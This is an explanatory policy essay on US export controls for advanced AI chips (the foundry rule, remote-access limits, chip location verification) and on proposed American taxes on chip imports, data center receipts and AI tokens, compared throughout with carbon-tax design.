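California charges electricity importers because it has no authority over power plants in other states. The United States has a similar problem with AI chips. It wants to keep the most powerful ones out of China, but most of the factories that make them are in Taiwan. Since October 2022 it has required companies to get a license before selling such chips to China and certain other countries. A license requirement doesn't put a price on sales, but the government still has to choose a point of obligation, as it would for a tax.

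In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put much of the duty of due diligence on the companies that make and package advanced chips. Lawyers call its rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the foundry rule, after foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The rule is the closest existing match to a carbon tax at the refinery, since it makes a few large plants responsible for a product that many other companies will use.

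The foundry rule only partly resembles upstream carbon pricing because it sets neither a price nor a cap. TSMC may make as many AI chips as Nvidia orders, as long as the chips go to permitted buyers. A similar rule for refineries would let drivers burn any amount of gasoline and only require refineries to keep it away from listed customers.

### A presumption and three ways to rebut it

American export controls can apply to chips made in Taiwan because of the tools used to make them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls cover a chip made abroad if the chip, or a major part of the plant that made it, is a direct product of certain American technology or software. The Bureau says that making advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools, so the rule covers nearly all of them.

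The foundry rule applies to foundries and to packagers, which the Bureau calls "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test" companies. When they export an advanced logic chip, meaning one made with a 16/14-nanometer or newer process, they must presume that it is an AI chip for data centers and follow the license requirements for those chips. Phone and laptop chips are also made with these processes, so the presumption would cover a large part of the industry if nobody could rebut it.

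The simplest rebuttal depends on who designed the chip. The Bureau published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, whose word a foundry can accept on how powerful a chip is. It also recognizes "authorized" designers, which are companies based in Taiwan or certain allied countries that agree to let the foundry report their details to the Bureau every quarter. Even with approval, Nvidia still needs a license to sell a powerful AI chip to China.

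For other designers, a company has to count transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, it can certify that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. If another company packages the chip, that company can certify the count, as long as it is one of 24 packagers the Bureau has approved.

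The rule estimates the count by multiplying the area of a die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer, by the number of transistors the process can fit per square millimeter. At 100 million per square millimeter, a 200-square-millimeter die counts as 20 billion transistors. A package with one such die falls below the limit, but a package with two counts as 40 billion and remains subject to the presumption. For comparison, Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion. The limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory will rise to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports from 2029 on.

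This arrangement resembles a tax on crude oil with a credit for asphalt. Both treat the product as harmful unless the company provides evidence that it isn't. The Carbon Tax Center preferred rebates to exemptions for the same reason. However, a laboratory can measure the carbon in asphalt, while a transistor count only shows that a chip is probably too weak for advanced AI. It doesn't show how anyone will use a chip above the limit.

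### The order that TSMC missed

Before 2025 the Bureau's warning sign for foundries was a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control line. A foundry might not learn that a packager would combine its dies into a more powerful product, and a customer contract could bar the foundry from studying the design.

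In a well-known failure of these controls, Huawei obtained a die made by TSMC, even though the United States had cut it off from TSMC in 2020. TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, found the die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip in October 2024. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die, although Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 the Bureau put 14 companies in China and two in Singapore on its list of restricted firms, with Sophgo among them.

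The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million such dies, according to government officials. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, which uses two dies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress a few months later that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. At that rate, Huawei would take five years to make a million.

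Enforcing a rule at a few large plants therefore makes each evasion potentially more damaging, which the counts of refineries don't measure. One driver in 244 million who cheats on a gasoline tax causes a trivial loss, but when one foundry makes nearly all the advanced chips, a single false customer can obtain a large share of the chips the rule was meant to withhold.

The Bureau responded by requiring more of the foundries. It reasoned that the reporting burden would be "minimal" because few companies can make these chips, and those companies can help check the much larger number of designers and packagers they work with. Economists make essentially the same argument for taxing refineries.

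The Bureau's paperwork estimates support this. It expected 375 more license applications a year, at about 29 minutes each, and 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. Together these come to about 570 hours, or roughly a third of one person's working year. American power companies, by comparison, spend close to $290 million a year reporting under the Acid Rain Program. But the Bureau counted only the time spent filling in forms, not the cost of investigating customers or the sales that foundries lose when a customer cannot get approval.

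### What is in force in December 2026

The Trump administration kept the foundry rule and tightened it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing AI chips worldwide that the government had never enforced.

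The presumption still applies, but fewer designers can rebut it with a transistor count. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the government already required licenses to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. If a designer or its ultimate parent is located in any of these countries, a count from the foundry or packager no longer rebuts the presumption. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that such a designer must generally be approved or authorized.

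Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a networking chip with 20 billion transistors, which TSMC makes and an approved packager assembles. In October the packager could have certified the transistor count and shipped the chip without an AI-chip license. In December certifying the count no longer helps, and the companies handling the same chip must treat it as an AI chip unless the start-up has the government's approval.

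The November rule also requires a license to ship an advanced AI chip to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, because Israel is not an eligible country. They face immediate disruption unless the Bureau has already approved them.

Authorized status is temporary. It was due to narrow in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer in an eligible country keeps the status only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. A designer that applies on 31 December will lose the status at the end of June 2027 unless the Bureau has approved it by then. The Bureau expected the extension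 to result in 20 more approved designers.

Foundries also lose business because of the extra checks. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, describes the approved-packager route as a fast track that Samsung and Korean packagers used for designers in third countries. The US closed it to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies. The rule does not distinguish shell companies from real start-ups in the same country, so both now have to ask for approval.

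### How many companies make AI chips

The steps in the supply chain differ greatly in how many companies a regulator would have to watch.

| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | 1: ASML |
| Leading-edge logic | 3: TSMC, Samsung and Intel, with TSMC making nearly all the AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging of advanced logic | 24 on the Bureau's 2025 list, but one company dominates the packaging that AI chips need |
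| Chip design | 33 on the Bureau's 2025 list of approved designers |

Akimitsu's concentration score of 8,100 for advanced packaging implies that the largest company has between 81% and 90% of the market. The score is the sum of the companies' squared market shares, so a share above 90% would exceed 8,100 by itself, and the total could not reach 8,100 if the largest share were below 81%. Many of the 24 approved packagers do simpler work, such as testing phone chips. Two of them, HT Micron in Brazil and KESM in Malaysia, are based in countries that the government now considers likely routes for diversion.

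Even counting all 24 packagers and 33 designers, the list is far shorter than the 2,139 collection points in Metcalf and Weisbach's carbon tax. A regulator could realistically know every company on it. A company also could not easily build an advanced fab in secret, because it would need ASML's machines and usually ASML's engineers to keep them running. ASML is therefore likely to know where its most advanced machines are.

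New fabs also take years to build. TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there around the end of 2024, even with its experience and American government support. A company shut out of TSMC's fabs cannot quickly find another manufacturer, whereas a refinery that pays a carbon tax may lose customers to foreign refineries within weeks. This is the strongest reason for regulating at the factory, and it doesn't apply to data centers, which developers can build faster and in many more countries.

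### Finding the chips that went astray

A factory rule does not stop a permitted buyer from reselling a chip. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is 70% of the most that Kessler expected Huawei to make in 2025. The wide range suggests that people outside the smuggling networks know little about how many chips are smuggled.

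Prosecutors have since brought larger cases. *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 67,000 chips, but the charges are allegations and may cover equipment other than AI servers.

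According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Nvidia said that authorities and journalists had found only "insignificant" diversion compared with the computing power China already has. The claim covers only discovered cases, and Nvidia has an interest in it as the seller. One of its customers, the Singaporean company Megaspeed, is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws.

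Congress has moved toward requiring chip makers to help find their products. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be an inspection of the buyer's premises, a sworn statement from a company or a signal from the chip itself. The signal is the hardest to evade, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that it was also the cheapest, Infobae reports.

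The time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometers. The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometers of the server, which rules out mainland China. A slower reply would not show whether the chip was near or far, since a busy network can also cause delay.

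In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. On 30 November it announced that its customers abroad that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use software that can report the chips' location for government audits.

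The bill's wording leaves room for weaker checks. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lists "periodic" inspections among the acceptable mechanisms. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move anything incriminating off the site before they arrive. An annual visit to a warehouse would be a much weaker check than a monthly signal from every chip.

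The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose consent it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The defense bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act.

The Chip Security Act would help the government locate a diverted chip but would not let anyone switch it off. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced processors need a license to operate, which each chip would have to verify before it connects. Location checks resemble Europe's requirement that fuel suppliers know who will burn their fuel. The checks make the upstream rule more reliable by adding some of the downstream monitoring that the rule was supposed to avoid.

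### Chips just below the line

Whether a chip is controlled depends on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The main threshold for data center chips is 4,800, with a lower one for chips that have high performance for their area.

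Any such threshold gives chip makers a reason to design products just under it. Williams warned of a similar problem with unregulated substitutes for a taxed fuel. The first American rule, in 2022, controlled chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with one another. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The Bureau decided that certain uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as controlled ones for training AI models, and it tightened the rule in October 2023.

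Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400, so a buyer would need nearly seven to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. But the H20 had more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes compared with 80, and memory often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model. The rule therefore held back training much more than inference. In April 2025, the government began requiring licenses for the H20 as well.

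In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened export controls by replacing a presumption of refusing licenses for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. The government allowed some sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China but still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months ending in October 2026.

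The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. A fixed ban leaves officials less room to make exceptions than case-by-case review does. The act would still allow sales of less powerful chips, and a buyer with enough money and electricity can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

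### China's own factories

The AI chips that China makes because of export controls are the equivalent of leakage under a carbon price. China wanted its own chip industry before 2022 and would have made some AI chips anyway, so its total output is an upper limit on this kind of leakage.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, more than the government estimate Kessler gave of at most 200,000. A 910C performs about 80% as many operations per second as an H100, so the planned 2026 output would equal about 480,000 H100s by that measure.

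Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's existing AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, and that this total was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, with new chips accounting for 35 million. Huawei's planned output would be about 1.4% of that 35 million.

Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25% of its data center revenue in China. If Chinese buyers would have taken 20% of the world's new chips without controls, the controls would be keeping up to 7 million H100 equivalents from them in 2026. Huawei's output would replace about 7% of that. Doubling this estimate to allow for other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, gives 14%. Both figures are near the lower end of the 5 to 30% range that economists estimate for carbon leakage. They slightly overstate the replacement, because China would have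 made some of the chips without the controls, but they omit the chips that China smuggles, rents or buys legally.

The rate could rise considerably over time. Controls give Chinese chip makers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and the income pays for new factories. For now, these factories need foreign machines. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, mostly from machines less advanced than the ones it sells to TSMC. The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the act as compelling allies, but Eastland reports that American officials would first negotiate and then impose the controls themselves. Congress has softened the bill so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American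 permission.

Controlling chipmaking machines would move the point of obligation one more step upstream, to a stage of the supply chain with even fewer companies. As with oil wells, going further upstream has drawbacks. The same machines make chips for AI, phones and cars, so the rule would affect many more products. The sellers are also Dutch and Japanese companies, whose governments may not agree to the controls.

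### What a production limit would leave running

Suppose the United States and its allies went much further than the foundry rule and stopped all production of AI chips at the end of 2026. The 50 million H100 equivalents already in use would keep working, and most would be new because the stock had been growing so fast. If each chip lasted five years, the stock would shrink as follows.

| Years after production stops | Computing power still in use |
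|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 5 | 0% |

After three years, only the chips from 2024 and earlier would have retired. The stock had grown about elevenfold since then, so developers would still have more than 90% of their computing power. They would probably have more than this estimate suggests, since owners would have a reason to keep old chips running when they couldn't buy new ones. Winkelman and colleagues found that permits for new cars would have the same weakness.

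Similarly, if production in 2026 had been half as large, the stock at the end of the year would have been only about 35% smaller, at about 32 million H100 equivalents instead of 50 million. Limits are more useful to a government that wants to slow the growth of computing power. Chips less than a year old make up about 70% of the stock, so a limit on new chips quickly reduces how much developers can add. If production stopped at the end of 2026, the stock would not reach 165 million a year later, as it would if it kept growing at the 2026 rate.

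Export controls face a version of this problem because Chinese companies could use chips without owning them. After the United States tightened its rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centers there rented computing power to companies in China, which seemed legal because the chips never went to China. The Bureau now says its 2023 rule already prohibited this, a reading that surprised the industry.

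The November 2026 rule deals with the practice at the data center by requiring an exporter to get a license if it knows that covered chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that gives a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch's calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running nonstop at full speed, 750 H100s would take about four years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. The limit is therefore well below what a company would need for the largest training runs, though it allows smaller ones.

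Exporters must keep records of how the data center checks who owns its customers, and it counts as a warning sign if the data center cannot provide this information. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or videos, so the Bureau must also learn what some of the chips are used for. Unlike the foundry rule, this rule can apply to chips that are already installed. A data center abroad needs a license to start renting covered chips to a Chinese company above the limit, and data centers that were already doing so before the rule have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

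## American taxes on imported chips, data centers and AI tokens

The export rules determine who may buy an AI chip but do not set its price. In 2026 American politicians also turned to taxes, at three different points in the supply chain. President Trump imposed a duty on certain imported chips, the only one of these taxes that has become law. Senators Ron Wyden and Ruben Gallego, both Democrats, proposed taxing the revenue of data centers. Representative Greg Casar, also a Democrat, introduced a bill to tax AI tokens, the units of text that models process, each a short word or part of a longer one.

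### A duty that depends on the buyer

Proclamation 11002, which Trump signed on 14 January 2026, imposes a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced AI chips. The White House named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The importer pays, as with other customs duties. Customs officers have little trouble recognizing these chips because so few companies design them.

The exemptions are harder to administer. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* lists exempt uses that include American data centers, research, start-ups, repairs, the public sector, and consumer and industrial products outside data centers. An H200 bound for an exempt data center in Ohio looks the same as one subject to duty, so the importer has to state what the chip is for, and somebody has to check later whether that was true. Europe's fuel suppliers have the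 same difficulty in finding out who will burn their gas.

Because the exemptions cover most uses inside the United States, the duty probably falls mainly on chips that enter the country and then leave. The government began allowing some H200 sales to China in the same month. If Nvidia has since stopped those sales, as Eastland reports, the duty may now raise very little revenue.

In the summer the Commerce Department was considering a much broader tariff. Tom's Hardware cites a Politico report, based on eight unnamed sources, that the new duties might also cover laptops, game consoles and data center servers, and that the exemptions might end. Including servers would close a gap, since a duty on separate chips encourages importers to bring them in already mounted in servers.

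Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants to let each company import chips duty-free, up to a limit based on how much it has promised to produce in the United States. Under a similar rule in a January trade agreement with Taiwan, a company building new American plants can import up to 2.5 times its current American capacity without duty. Once the plants are finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times.

Suppose a company can make 10,000 wafers a month in the United States. While building new plants, it could import the equivalent of 25,000. If those plants raised its capacity to 15,000, its allowance would fall to 22,500. The company would need a capacity of about 16,700 to keep its original allowance.

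Industry representatives objected that an allowance based on current capacity would not cover what the big data center companies are buying. TSMC has committed $265 billion to its Arizona site but expects to have only about 30% of its most advanced capacity there when the site is complete. The White House defends the plan as a way to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. If the tariff brought all of it back, companies would import no chips and the tariff would raise no revenue.

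### Who bears the duty

Under the irrelevance result, it makes no difference whether the chip maker or its customer sends the tax to the government. How the two share the cost depends heavily on how buyers respond to price when one seller dominates the market.

A hypothetical chip costs $10,000 to make. Buyers want 45,000 of them at $55,000 each, and 1,000 fewer for every $1,000 the price rises. Without a duty, the seller's most profitable price is $55,000. With a 25% duty on every chip, it falls to $45,000. The duty is then $11,250, and the buyer pays $56,250. The buyer bears only $1,250 of the duty, and the seller bears the other $10,000. The seller's profit falls from about $2.03 billion to $1.53 billion, and the government collects about $490 million.

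That result comes from assuming that sales fall by a fixed number of chips for each dollar added to the price. Economists often assume instead that a 1% price increase always reduces sales by the same percentage. In that case the seller would keep its price at $55,000, and buyers would pay the whole $13,750 duty. Nobody outside the industry knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI chips.

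The result changes again in a shortage, when Nvidia can sell every chip that TSMC can package. If all its customers owed the duty, Nvidia would have to absorb it, because the price would already be the highest at which that many chips would sell. But if Nvidia can sell to exempt data centers or foreign buyers at the old price, it has no reason to offer anyone a discount. Customers who owe the duty must then pay 25% more or go without. The duty changes where the chips go but not how many are sold, as in reshuffling.

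### Wyden's tax on data center receipts

Wyden is the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee and will chair it in 2027. His plan first appeared in August in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). Companies would pay an excise tax at a "low single-digit rate" on the gross receipts (revenue before subtracting costs) of their American data centers.

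The point of obligation is the data center operator, the company that runs the site and can sell its services. The operator is often, but not always, the owner. The staff would exclude internet infrastructure, small corporate computer rooms that serve a company's own workforce, and small local operators, unless they sell to a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company).

The tax would also exempt equipment that operators installed before 2024, except at the largest companies. A data center with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less tax. Unlike the chip duty, the tax would still apply to most AI chips already in use, because companies bought most of them after 2023.

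Receipts are a poor measure when a company uses its own data center, because a company like Meta doesn't bill itself for computing. The staff propose a minimum taxable amount, based on cost, for the largest operators and customers. This would be the sum of part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as electricity and wages, and a profit markup. The operator would pay tax on that amount or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

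Suppose a data center's equipment and buildings cost $10 billion and the rule counted a fifth of that each year. With $500 million in yearly expenses and a 20% markup, its minimum receipts would be $3 billion. At a rate of 3%, the owner would owe $90 million a year even if it sold nothing to anyone else.

The staff suggest applying this minimum to, for example, operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets. They would also apply it to any data center that devotes more than half of its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. A small operator might have to ask its main customer how much that customer spends with the operator's competitors. The tax would therefore require some information from further down the chain as well as the operator's accounts.

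The staff left open how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers, but data centers in space would owe the tax on services sold to American customers.

### The case for taxing receipts, and its cost

Corporate income taxes collect little from the leading AI developers. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. He also reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A data center operator owes a receipts tax even when it makes no profit, and the tax is harder to reduce with deductions.

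For the same reason, it can take a large share of a thin profit. If a data center takes in $100 million and spends $95 million, a 3% tax takes $3 million of its $5 million profit. An operator with the same revenue and $70 million in costs pays $3 million out of a $30 million profit. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that, on top of existing taxes, even a low single-digit rate could push the total above 100% of profits in some parts of the country. Operators could pass part of the tax on to customers, which would protect some of their profit but raise the price of computing.

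Gallego's proposal would have a larger effect. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes a white paper in which he calls for a 10% tax on data center gross revenue. If the thin-margin operator above kept its prices the same, it would owe $10 million, twice its profit.

Another option is to tax the electricity that data centers use. Virginia approved the first statewide tax of this kind in June 2026 but kept a billion-dollar tax break for the industry (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

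Electricity resembles fuel more closely than chips do, because data centers use more of it when they compute more, and utilities already meter it. But a low tax on electricity would add little to the cost of computing. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $110 to the cost of a year of continuous use. The chip itself is worth tens of thousands of dollars. Meter readings also don't show how much electricity went to AI rather than video streaming, and each new generation of chips does more computation per kilowatt-hour.

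### How few companies own the chips

Gasoline is easier to tax at the refinery than at the vehicle because there are far more vehicles than refineries. In the AI supply chain, the number of potential taxpayers grows far less between the factory and the data center. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together owned more than 60%.

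These companies are also buying most of the new equipment. Wyden's staff expected hyperscalers to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, a company that spent nothing on buildings or power would have to buy more than 600,000 AI chips to reach the staff's $25 billion threshold, so few companies could do so.

A tax authority could therefore reach more than half of the world's AI computing power through five American companies, though some of their data centers are abroad. AI chips are more like coal than gasoline because a few large companies use most of them. Moving the tax from data centers to chip importers would save some paperwork, but far less than taxing refineries instead of drivers.

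The rest of the capacity is spread among many owners, including specialized cloud companies, Chinese firms, governments and universities. A tax limited to the largest operators would give developers a reason to rent from smaller ones, so Wyden's staff would also consider the customer's size.

### Casar's tax on tokens

Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), puts the obligation closest to the user. It was introduced on 6 August 2026 and has two co-sponsors, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The tax would pay for a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

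Under a bill led by Rep. Greg Casar, a large AI company would pay the higher of two amounts, one based on the value of the tokens it sells and the other on its revenue from AI products (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue when unemployment is 5% or lower (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Both rates would rise as unemployment increases.

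The two calculations differ most for companies that sell below their usual prices. Suppose a company sells subscriptions for $200 million, and its subscribers use tokens that would cost $500 million at the prices it charges businesses. If officials valued the tokens at those prices, the token calculation would give $10 million and the revenue calculation $6 million, and the company would owe the higher amount. The token calculation gives the higher amount when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue.

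Taxing tokens by value is more sensible than charging a fixed amount for each one, because a token from a small model takes far less computation than one from a large model, and companies divide text into tokens differently. But a tax on value requires someone to decide what tokens are worth when customers don't buy them individually.

Most of the taxpayers would be a few large developers. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt, according to PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes legislation. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case because there may be no sale to tax. Under the bill, a company that deploys such a model pays if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The tax office would have to judge why a business adopted a piece of software, which is much harder than checking its sales figures. There could also be thousands of potential taxpayers.

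Because the tax applies to sales, a company would owe nothing for training a model until customers paid to use it. Companies that pay the tax could also lose business to foreign developers and free open-weight models.

The tax rate rises with unemployment, which makes it a kind of insurance against job losses. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of workers, the tax will raise little money. One weakness is that unemployment also rises in recessions unrelated to AI, so the rate might go up just as customers are cutting back.

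| | Chip duty | Wyden's draft | Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Chip importers | Data center operators | AI developers and sellers, and some businesses that deploy open-weight models |
| How many | Probably few | Mostly a few large companies, plus smaller operators | A few large companies, possibly many deployers |
| What is measured | Value of the imported chip, and its intended use | Receipts, or a minimum based on costs | Value of tokens or AI revenue |
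| What escapes | Exempt uses, chips already in the country, data centers abroad | Small operators, most equipment from before 2024, possibly data centers abroad | Training runs, some research and nonprofit uses, many uses of open-weight models |
| Status in December 2026 | 25% duty imposed in January; officials considered a wider one in the summer | Draft text released in October, with no rate set | In committee |

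Gallego's 10% tax is still only a proposal in a white paper. Casar's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first, and Mayer Brown expects sponsors to reintroduce their proposals in the next Congress.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027, after an election in which data centers were a major issue. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), the law firm Akin estimates that they would still need four or five Republican votes in the Senate. Akin also says that Senator Chuck Schumer and two colleagues joined Wyden in releasing the data center tax. But the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) names the three only as co-sponsors of a separate unemployment benefits bill that Wyden released the same day.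 Support for the tax may therefore be narrower than Akin's account implies.

Republican senators have shown more interest in ending subsidies. Bernie Moreno of Ohio has introduced a 100% tax on the state and local incentives that large AI data centers receive. Several proposals, including Wyden's, would deny data centers bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. Akin considers such changes easier to pass than a new excise tax. Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass either on its own but might attach them to a larger bill, such as the next highway program, which needs more than $100 billion in new revenue.

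### Taxing equipment or taxing services

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines what governments should tax if machines take over most work and wage income shrinks. It distinguishes a tax on the stock of AI equipment from a tax on the flow of services that equipment produces. A duty on chips taxes the stock, since the buyer pays once however much the chip is used, while a token tax applies to the flow.

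Wyden's tax has features of both upstream and downstream taxes. It applies to services when operators sell them, but the minimum tax for large companies depends partly on what their equipment cost.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend raising tax revenue mostly from consumption while people remain the main consumers. A token tax fits this approach if it applies to final uses, such as a household's chatbot subscription, but not to sales to businesses. They would reserve taxes on computing equipment for a later and more speculative stage, in which AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it themselves. Taxes on consumption would then miss much of that output. In a simple version of their model, the best tax on the capital of such systems equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%.

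The reason for exempting business use comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax intermediate goods, the things businesses buy to make other things. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, applies this to computing power, which goes into drug research, weather forecasts and fraud detection. A tax would make these more expensive and push businesses toward costlier ways of doing the same work. He argues that once Korinek and Lockwood exempt businesses, only an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services remains.

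Albrecht also quotes the Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson, who told the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax is a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht agrees that it would slow automation but thinks the cost is too high. They disagree partly about whether companies already automate too much. The American tax system collects more from wages than from machines, and Casar's office presents the token tax partly as a way to offset the advantage this gives machines.

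Suppose a clerk can do an office task for $100, of which $10 is tax on the clerk's wages. If AI can do it for $95, the company saves $5 by automating, although the clerk's work costs society only $90. A 10% tax on the AI service raises its price to $104.50, so the company keeps the clerk, which is cheaper for society. But if AI can do the task for $85 and the tax is 20%, the price becomes $102. The company again keeps the clerk, and society spends $5 more than it needs to.

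A compute tax can therefore correct a bias in the tax system, but only if the rate is about right, and the right rate differs by task. Albrecht, citing the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, would fix the bias directly by changing how the government taxes workers and machines. This would avoid the need to define taxable computing. He expects any definition to be either so narrow that companies can avoid the tax or so broad that it covers phones and laptops. The direct fix would not compensate workers for other losses that the automating company doesn't pay for, such as a long period without a job.

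### Raising money and reducing harm

Coal burned in a power plant is also an intermediate good, yet most economists support taxing its carbon. The Diamond and Mirrlees argument is about raising revenue, while a carbon tax is meant to make buyers pay for damage that the price of coal leaves out. Korinek and Lockwood list taxing such damage among the standard lessons of public finance, and they explicitly exclude taxes that steer AI development from their analysis. Their case against taxing computing equipment therefore doesn't settle whether a government should tax it to reduce harm.

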